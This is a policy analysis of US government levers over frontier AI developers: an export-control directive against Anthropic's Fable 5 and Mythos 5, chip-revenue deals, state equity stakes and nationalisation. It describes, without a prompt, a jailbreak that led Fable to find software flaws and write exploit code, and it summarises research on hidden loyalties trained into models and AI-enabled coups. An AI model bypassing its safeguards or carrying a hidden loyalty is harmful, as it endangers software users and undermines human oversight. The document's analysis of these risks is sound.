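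BIS normally changes the rules by publishing a regulation. It can move faster with an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that a specified export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, and BIS can send the letter without approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. BIS has fairly regularly sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, often before it published a broader rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

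Under the US "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's home country. An engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague on a work visa may need the same licence she would need to email them to the colleague's home country. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

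### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, while the public got Fable, which had much stronger safeguards against hacking.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. He wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but he gave Anthropic no details.

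The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power but also competes with it. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. When they used it, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to the Treasury secretary (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

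*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public defence of the order, given by Trump's adviser David Sacks. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. In his view, the jailbreak could give users a working cyber weapon, and Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

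Anthropic complied but objected that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and warned that if the government applied that standard to everyone, developers could release almost no new models.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the Amazon findings and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

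Anthropic ran these tests itself, but officials released no evidence against them. The tests undermine the claim that the Amazon report revealed a new danger. They do not settle whether an attacker could have developed the technique further and unlocked the hacking skills that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. Officials who feared this had some reason to act before they were sure. However, testers from Anthropic, governments and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a jailbreak that unlocked those skills broadly.

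### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick's letter restricted access to the models by nationality. It did not forbid Americans to use them, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have excluded Americans abroad and still let in a French student in Boston. Anthropic could have started checking passports later, but it could not have done so by Friday evening.

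Business customers were an even harder problem. Many of them use an API, a connection through which their own software sends prompts to the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that these prompts may come from an internal tool or automated agent that many people use. An American company might have staff in Toronto who use Fable every day without Anthropic knowing. Because any mistake could lead to prosecution, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers.

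The order therefore took the models away from American security teams too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift it. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could also keep out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### Did Anthropic export anything?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of ECRA on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows "interim controls", which can include a private notice to one company. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

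Lawyers called the order unprecedented mainly because of its reach. Earlier letters typically covered particular buyers in particular countries, but this one covered every foreign national, including British hospital staff and Canadian engineers, even though the military intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to support a worldwide requirement. The department also had to treat using a model as an export, which it had never done.

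Its case is strongest for the model's weights. They are plausibly "technology", so giving them to a foreign employee is plausibly a deemed export. But the weights stay on the provider's servers, so customers never receive them.

Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build attack software. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work.

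The claim that access is itself an export is weaker. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its controls. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The vote suggests most members thought BIS lacked that power.

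Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software. In "distillation", a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation with reverse-engineering object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every chat with a model one.

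Under the published rules, the department could probably restrict foreign employees who handled the weights, but it had a weak case for restricting customers. No court is known to have ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

### What Anthropic gave to end the order

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

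By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The classifier applied to Americans and foreigners alike, which shows that a rule about nationality was poorly suited to the problem.

Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. The company had been working with government testers for nearly two years, so it might have made some of these promises anyway.

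The letter also affected other developers. The executive order of 2 June disclaimed any new licensing power over frontier models, but ten days later officials imposed a licence requirement under an older law. In July a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer cooperate voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines a request, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-5.6, therefore has to consider that BIS might restrict its model.

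### Licences in exchange for money

The US government has bargained for a share of chip revenue in return for export licences. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip the company had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. It reversed that decision in the summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China in return for licences. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet published a rule for collecting the money.

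In December 2025 President Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip for a 25% payment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in testimony on 1 December 2026 that Trump first demanded 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*).

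The government collects the 25% as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and could go straight to China, but a January 2026 rule requires them to pass first through the United States, where an independent laboratory checks that they do not exceed the permitted performance. Chips that will stay in American data centres, laboratories or consumer products are exempt, so the tariff may apply only to chips that will be re-exported.

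In July Kessler reported only "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and Chinese buyers also need import permission from their own government. But by November the Commerce Department had approved nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. An H200 does about as much computing as an H100, so the approved chips have almost as much capacity as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Approved chips are not necessarily delivered, so the tariff collected cannot be calculated from this figure.

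Huang has told Congress that the Chinese market Nvidia left behind is worth about $100 billion a year. Sales there could pay for research on Nvidia's next chips, and Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia have less reason to help a domestic rival improve. Fortune (2025) reported that Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth, objected that the first deal replaced careful judgments about Chinese military power with "political whim and personalist politics". A government might reasonably accept a small military risk for a large economic gain, but a payment doesn't make a chip less useful to an army, so the government should weigh the risk before it discusses the price. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals.

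### The constitutional objection

The Constitution forbids taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. The Supreme Court reads this Export Clause broadly. It has struck down a tax on bills of lading, the documents that accompany shipped goods, and taxes on insurance for export cargoes. But it allowed a general income tax on a company that mostly exported, because the tax did not single out exports.

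The 15% deal fits badly with these cases, because the companies would have owed the money only on sales to China. Fortune (2025) reports that Derek Scissors of the conservative American Enterprise Institute called it about as standard a tax as one could find. ECRA also forbids the government from charging a fee "in connection with" a licence application.

Using a tariff lets the administration argue that it is taxing an import. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, and the Supreme Court has accepted that this can include duties. But if the chips enter the country only so that the government can charge for letting them leave, the Congressional Research Service writes, officials are arguably "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". A court could find that the tariff is really a licence fee or an export tax.

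The administration can reply that the tariff might also apply to a few chips that stay in the country, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips in America. Courts have also traditionally deferred to presidents on tariffs, though a 2024 Supreme Court ruling may have made them less likely to do so. On substance, the critics seem to have the better case, because the exemptions mean the tariff does little except collect money on exports.

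This legal challenge may never reach court, because the companies with the clearest right to bring it are the ones that owe the tariff, and they want the sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called access to China "a big gift" and said the company would pay the same 25% on its newer Blackwell chips if the government asked.

### Export control as safety regulation

Export control has advantages for a government that fears an immediate attack. Lutnick needed no new law, and Anthropic disabled the models within hours of receiving his letter. He could end the controls with another letter once he was satisfied with the company's changes.

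Courts have limited power to intervene because Congress exempted ECRA from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies. A company generally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess officials about foreign intelligence threats. According to Rasser, Legion tried to meet the higher legal standard by arguing that no statute gave Commerce the power to issue the directive.

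The same features make mistakes hard to correct. The public learned the letter's wording only because Bloomberg obtained it. Another developer could not have learned from the order how to avoid receiving one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked for the technical evidence, the criteria for lifting the order and any tests of rival models. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA requires for identifying emerging technologies.

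Targeting a single company also makes the government's motives suspect. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner noted that the same administration had loosened other export controls and questioned whether security was the real reason. But Anthropic had itself publicly warned about Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a cybersecurity researcher who said the company had described its product "as a munition in every press release". Hostility and genuine alarm could both have influenced the order, and without published reasons outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered.

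Even a well-founded order may achieve little if users can switch to another model. A letter to Anthropic does not affect access to Kimi K2.7, and it does not stop American criminals from using any model. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that earlier restrictions on satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment encouraged buyers to turn to other suppliers. He also warns that loose controls let technology leak to China and Russia, and he sees neither approach as clearly better. The argument that users can switch is weaker for Mythos than for Fable, because Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Keeping Mythos from hostile intelligence services could at least have given defenders some time.

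### A public process instead

Rasser proposes that Congress create an independent agency to review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to check a claim such as Amazon's before issuing a temporary order. It would then have to publish a written decision within 30 days, or the order would lapse. It would require a patch for a narrow jailbreak, restrict access for a more serious one, and issue an emergency order with a classified review for an acute threat. Companies could appeal to a court. Anthropic also wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe models, and its chief executive called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

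One objection to relying on Congress is that it is too slow for models that change every few months. Just Security suggested that without broader regulation, Commerce might have no alternative to private, one-off directives. Kessler went further, telling Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Passing a law is slow, which is a good reason to let officials use the powers they have while Congress debates. It is a weaker reason to oppose the law, because a statute that takes two years to pass can still authorise an order within hours, as ECRA did in June. Rasser's 72-hour review would be slower than Lutnick's letter, but the Amazon report came from researchers who had told the government about the weakness, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. Three days of checking might have shown that other models could do the same things.

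BIS could remove some of the secrecy without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency publish a temporary control in its category for newly identified technologies. Every developer would then know which capabilities require a licence, and the same threshold would apply to Anthropic and its competitors. The rule would still depend on the doubtful claim that using a model counts as an export, so a customer like Legion could challenge it in court.

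## State ownership, from minority stakes to nationalisation

The US government's 25% cut of Nvidia's H200 sales to China brings in money but gives officials no say in how Nvidia runs its business. Shares can provide both, because a shareholder has a claim on the company's value and can usually vote on its board. By July 2026 the Trump administration had put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals for shares or similar rights, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). The companies include chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms. None of the reported stakes is in a frontier AI developer, but that summer the president, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders all promoted some form of public stake in such companies.

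### Passive shares: Intel

Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. It was due grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories. In August 2025 the administration in effect converted the grants into shares. The Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a stake that Intel put at 9.9% of the company.

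The US government's stake in Intel is "passive", with no board seat or special right to information, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. About a third of the shares sit in escrow until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. The government also gave up its right to reclaim money or share profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant. On paper, it exchanged some enforceable conditions for an investment that gives it very little control.

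The government paid $8.9 billion for its stake, which was worth $42 billion by July 2026, though chip stocks in general had also risen.

The government's influence over Intel goes beyond the contract. President Trump had called for the removal of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who agreed to the deal after what Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026) described as a charm offensive to repair relations. Having secured his job that way, Tan may listen carefully to the government, whatever its voting rights. Intel warned investors that the stake reduces other stockholders' voting and governance rights and may limit future transactions, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

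### Golden shares and board seats: US Steel

A golden share is a small shareholding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. The US government obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel for $14.1 billion. A lawyer interviewed by S&P Global said the share appears to carry no claim on profits. The share lets the government appoint one independent director and veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters, sending jobs abroad, cutting Nippon's promised $11 billion investment, and closing or idling plants.

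Trump said in a memorandum that he holds the share, and he named a Commerce Department official to exercise its powers. While he is president, the company needs his consent or that official's. After that, it will need consent from the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The administration used the golden share within three months. In September 2025 US Steel told 800 workers at Granite City, Illinois, that production there would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found out, and the administration invoked the share to halt the shutdown, Fortune (2025) reported. The government has no formal power to change Intel's plans in this way, even though its Intel stake is worth far more than the golden share, which has no apparent financial value.

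A golden share in an AI developer could let a government veto a sale to foreign owners, the transfer of model weights abroad or the release of a model above some level of hacking ability, all decisions that officials can list in advance. A veto would be much less useful for getting a company to build something, or for judging the thousands of small choices that engineers make during training. A government director would learn about such choices earlier than an outside regulator, but American company law requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders. A director who simply carried out White House instructions could face a lawsuit.

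### Majority control

A state with more than half the votes can normally elect the board and replace the management. The US government held 60.8% of General Motors after the 2008 financial crisis and had sold its last shares by December 2013, at a loss of $10.5 billion, according to The Daily Wire, a conservative news site. But it had already forced out the chief executive, Rick Wagoner, before it owned any of those shares. It could do so because the company needed a rescue, which an AI developer with plenty of private investors would not.

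Owning most of an AI company's shares may not give a government control either. Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of Meta's shares but controls most of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. To control such companies, a government would also have to acquire these voting or appointment rights.

Even a majority owner has to consider the interests of the other shareholders, who can sue if it runs the business in ways that harm them. Nationalisation, the transfer of a private firm or control of it to the state, can remove those shareholders altogether. The state then sets the budget and decides what the company builds, but it also has to fund the company. China's government and the Gulf monarchies already own stakes in their countries' AI companies.

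### OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman first suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the public hold a stake in AI companies. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. On 5 June Trump told reporters that making Americans partners in AI "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

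Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments. Mueller (2026) reported in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* that officials had still not chosen in mid-June. Executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly.

Around the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth.

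The timing looked awkward because officials were still holding up the full release of GPT-5.6. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic said the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favour, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Altman had already been suggesting the idea for more than a year, so the delay cannot explain where it came from, though it may explain why OpenAI named a specific figure that week.

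PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported on 6 July that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake. That seems to conflict with Trump's remark a month earlier that he had spoken to "all of them". Anthropic did not oppose the principle of a government stake, and its June policy paper had mentioned national wealth funds with stakes in AI.

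No company had announced a deal by early December 2026. According to Axios, a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the Intel purchase relied on the CHIPS Act and no similar law covers AI developers. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November has also raised the price of a stake. Five per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $75 billion, and its directors would have to explain to public shareholders why they were giving it away.

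### The Sanders levy

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced on 18 June, would take half of each large AI company through a one-time tax payable in shares. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. A company that also has other businesses would have 90 days to separate them.

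The companies would issue new shares to pay the tax. As American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains, a company with 100 shares would create another 100 and hand them to the Treasury. An investor who had owned 10% would then own 5%. The levy applies to every class of share, so founders could not keep control by holding shares with extra votes.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplies, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Their representatives on company boards would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even when this hurt the company financially. Shareholders could not sue them for it, so the usual limit on a government director would not apply.

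*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a 5% annual payout would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The payout would total about $350 billion a year, but AI developers mostly spend their earnings on growth. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Mueller that he expects no normal dividends "for a very long time". Without dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to pay households. Selling 5% of its holdings would cut its stake from 50% to 47.5% in the first year, so the promised regular payments conflict with the goal of lasting control.

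Shareholders would sue. The bill calls the levy an excise tax, but they could argue that it takes property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. No court has ruled on a levy quite like it.

Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

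David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI czar but still advised the president, attacked the idea of public stakes in AI companies on 5 June. According to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he wrote that he could "almost support" it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public with talk of job losses. His serious objection was that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and give officials a system they could use to watch citizens, rewrite history and reward approved behaviour. Trump endorsed the idea of public stakes within hours.

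A week later Sacks defended the order that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. A temporary security measure differs from permanent ownership, but the episode showed how much control officials can exercise over a company without owning any of it.

### Shareholder, customer and regulator

If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI in June, its request to delay GPT-5.6 would have affected its own investment. A delay that took 2% off the company's value would have cost the fund holding the stake about $850 million. That is a small sum in the federal budget, but it would matter more to the officials who ran the fund, and politicians who had promised voters a yearly cheque might press for an earlier release. The government would also have a different conflict of interest as a customer, because a Pentagon official choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic would know that a contract with OpenAI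 raised the value of a public asset.

Altman's plan for equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce favouritism among them. It would not help a start-up outside the fund, and it would give the government a financial reason to oppose safety rules that lowered profits across the industry. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. American Action Forum warns that competing companies could also start to coordinate if government representatives with the same instructions sat on their boards. For this reason, Congress limits when private investors can place the same person on the boards of two competitors.

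The usual remedy is to hold the shares in a separate fund with limited votes. The fund's managers would serve fixed terms and have no contact with the agencies that buy or test AI models. They could vote in the same proportions as the other shareholders, except on a short public list of matters such as a foreign takeover. Copying the terms of the US government's stake in Intel would be a poor substitute, because a shareholder that always votes with the board protects the company's managers from the other shareholders.

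Norway's oil fund is the usual model for such arrangements, but it invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government regulates few of the companies it part-owns. An American AI fund would hold shares in companies that American officials supervise. Limiting the fund's voting rights would also defeat Sanders's main purpose, which is to let the public block harmful decisions. Congress would have to decide whether the fund should be a passive investor or a means of democratic control.

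Existing practice does not inspire much confidence. Roytburg found no single official list of the government's stakes. At least four agencies hold them, and only one has clear legal authority to own shares. By contrast, the 2008 bank rescue fund had its own inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. Roytburg also reports that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. The White House replied that his children manage his assets in a trust, and nobody has alleged insider trading. Still, rules for an AI fund would need to cover officials' personal holdings.

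### Forecasts of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running some form of advanced AI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that officials would not leave a technology with decisive military value to start-ups that could not protect it from Chinese spies. He thought the companies might work with the government as defence contractors do, or form a joint venture with it and the cloud providers, while the core researchers moved to a secure site. He did not expect a literal seizure of the companies.

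Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, expected state control to grow more gradually. They thought the government would combine many separate measures, add stronger ones as its concerns grew, and seldom need to own anything. Soft nationalisation in this sense means growing state control over a firm without a transfer of ownership.

Events in 2026 so far fit the second forecast better. Officials pressured OpenAI and Anthropic through requests, purchasing and export controls without acquiring shares in either company. But Aschenbrenner's deadline is two years away, and his contractor model would look much like an advanced stage of soft nationalisation.

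Soft nationalisation is hard to disprove if every new rule counts as a step towards it. Food companies face inspections, licences and recalls without being considered nationalised. A more useful test is whether officials routinely make decisions that managers used to make, such as when to train a model and who may buy it. The evidence on that test is mixed, because officials influenced who could use GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, but for less than three weeks each time.

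Others have recommended a government project, not just predicted one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term federal contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international body to develop the most advanced AI, with member countries banning such work elsewhere. Unlike the commission's programme, which would need only Congress's approval, this plan would require rival governments to agree.

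### The legal path and the price

A president who seized an AI developer without authorisation from Congress would face the same obstacle as Truman, whose seizure of steel mills the Supreme Court struck down in *Youngstown*. Congress could authorise a takeover, and the Court interprets the Fifth Amendment's "public use" requirement very broadly, so any dispute would mostly be about "just compensation", which normally means the market price. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman 2026) argues for seizing the AI companies and giving their owners "$20 and bus fare", which is less than the Constitution requires.

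For the two big independent developers, market valuations give a rough price:

| Stake | Anthropic (November 2026, $1.5 trillion) | OpenAI (March 2026, $852 billion) | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $75 billion | $43 billion | $118 billion |
| 51% | $765 billion | $435 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| 100% | $1.5 trillion | $852 billion | $2.35 trillion |

Buying both outright would cost about a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The true cost is probably higher, because OpenAI's valuation is old and Mueller reported that its stock-market debut could value it at around $1 trillion. Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI sit inside larger companies, so a court would have to work out what each was worth alone. The government would get valuable assets, but they could quickly lose value if researchers left or foreign customers stopped trusting a state-owned supplier.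 It would also take on the running costs, including OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget, and most of the chips would still belong to cloud companies.

This price helps explain why governments prefer other means of control. Courts rarely award compensation when a regulation reduces a company's value without destroying it, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cost the Treasury nothing.

### The railways and the atom

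The United States has taken over a large private industry before. In December 1917, eight months after the country entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a 1916 law. The rival railway companies had failed to clear huge jams of freight cars bound for Atlantic ports. The government pooled their cars and tracks and kept most of their managers. Shareholders still owned the railways and received a rent that Congress based on average earnings over the previous three years. The companies got their lines back in March 1920.

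The episode shows that a temporary takeover can work without a purchase. But the railways were an old business with steady profits, which made a fair rent easy to calculate. The same formula would give Anthropic's owners almost nothing, because the company has been losing money and its value depends on future profits. Federal regulators had also supervised railway companies for 30 years and knew how they worked. Nobody could run a copy of a railway from another country, whereas Chinese developers would keep releasing models after an American takeover.

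The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a civilian commission ownership of the country's nuclear material and the plants that made it, and it made most information about nuclear weapons secret by default. Private contractors and universities still ran many of the sites. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors.

The US government built and paid for the atomic industry during the Second World War, so Congress did not have to nationalise it. Frontier AI, by contrast, has private owners, hundreds of millions of customers and widely published research. Officials could also control uranium, a scarce material, whereas a set of model weights fits on a few disks. Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, but companies also use them for many other purposes.

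The 1946 Act also cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, even though Britain had helped to develop the bomb under a wartime agreement. Close cooperation did not resume until 1958. Allies who gave up their own AI programmes to join an American one would run the same risk, since any new Congress could cut them off.

### Security, authority and racing

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends heavily on security. A state has counter-intelligence agencies, can vet staff thoroughly and can put its most sensitive work on isolated networks. But Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb despite the Manhattan Project's wartime secrecy. A single national project would also be the obvious target for every foreign intelligence service. Congress could get much of the security benefit without a takeover by ordering private developers to meet military security standards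 and paying for some of the work.

Another argument is that decisions affecting everyone should rest with people whom voters can remove. Nobody elected Altman or Amodei, and shareholders have no duty to care about people who will never buy the companies' products. This is a good argument for public authority, but not specifically for ownership. Ownership would give most day-to-day power to the president's appointees, whereas a statute lets Congress write the rules and courts enforce them. Voters would also know even less about a secret government project than they know about the unpublished framework for testing models.

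Common ownership might also slow the race between AI companies. Companies release models early partly because they fear a competitor will do so first, and rivals that agree to wait risk an antitrust case. A single owner could pause all its laboratories at once. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, accept that merging projects would reduce racing within the West, but point out that it could also speed up the race with China. If Washington took over American AI companies, the Chinese government would reasonably assume a military purpose. The benefit therefore depends on whether the merged project used its lead to proceed carefully, and a government that had nationalised the industry to beat China would be under pressure to keep moving fast.

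### Concentration of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets out the most detailed version of the case against concentrated control. Anyone trying to seize a state today needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep working, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group would no longer need their cooperation.

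They identify three dangers. Leaders could build military or government AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that many institutions then use. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

A single nationalised project would by design make the third danger worse, and it would make the first easy for a head of government to bring about. It would also remove a supplier's ability to refuse the government the way Anthropic refused the Pentagon. One company's refusal is a weak check when its rivals agree, but that dispute between two separate organisations at least brought the issue to the press and the courts.

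The same reasoning applies to private companies. Davidson and his co-authors list the heads of AI companies among those who might attempt a coup, and a chief executive whose company had a commanding lead could build a hidden loyalty into a model as easily as a general could. Supporters of nationalisation can reply that a government is checked by inspectors general, courts and elections, while a founder with special voting shares answers to almost nobody.

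The question is whether checks inside one public project would be stronger than rivalry among several companies under public supervision. Internal checks work only if officials can refuse the president without losing their jobs. The golden share in US Steel is a poor precedent, because its powers belong to Trump or his chosen official for as long as he is president. A small passive stake raises the danger of a coup much less, so the coup argument is a strong reason to avoid a single secret project but a weak one against a public wealth fund.

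### Talent and single points of failure

Many engineers would have good reasons to leave after a takeover. Much of their pay comes in shares, which would disappear, and foreign researchers might not get the clearances they needed. Some would object to military work. The atomic programme eased a similar problem by letting universities and contractors employ the scientists. A government could likewise pay market salaries through a contractor rather than put researchers on civil-service pay, but that would not replace the chance of becoming very rich or persuade anyone who objected on principle. If AI systems come to do most of the research, the loss of staff will matter less, but the danger of concentrated power will be greater.

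A merged project would also have fewer ways to discover its own mistakes. If every model came from one training method, a hidden flaw could affect all of them, and one theft could give away everything. A merged project would also lack rival models for comparison. In June 2026 Anthropic could test whether the hacking skills that alarmed officials were unique to Fable 5 only because other companies had built comparable models. A state owner could keep competing teams, as the United States did in 1952 when it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. But both laboratories answered to the same commission, which could compare their designs but had no outside rival to test its own judgment.

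## Regulation and the state's ability to check what firms do

A legislature can direct AI developers without owning shares in them, by passing a law that binds every developer of a certain kind and punishes those that break it. But the law's effect depends on how well regulators can enforce it. If a law requires developers to keep their models under control during testing, for example, officials have to find out that a model has escaped, check the developer's account of what happened, decide whether the escape broke the law, and impose a penalty large enough to matter. The law changes little if they fail at any of these steps.

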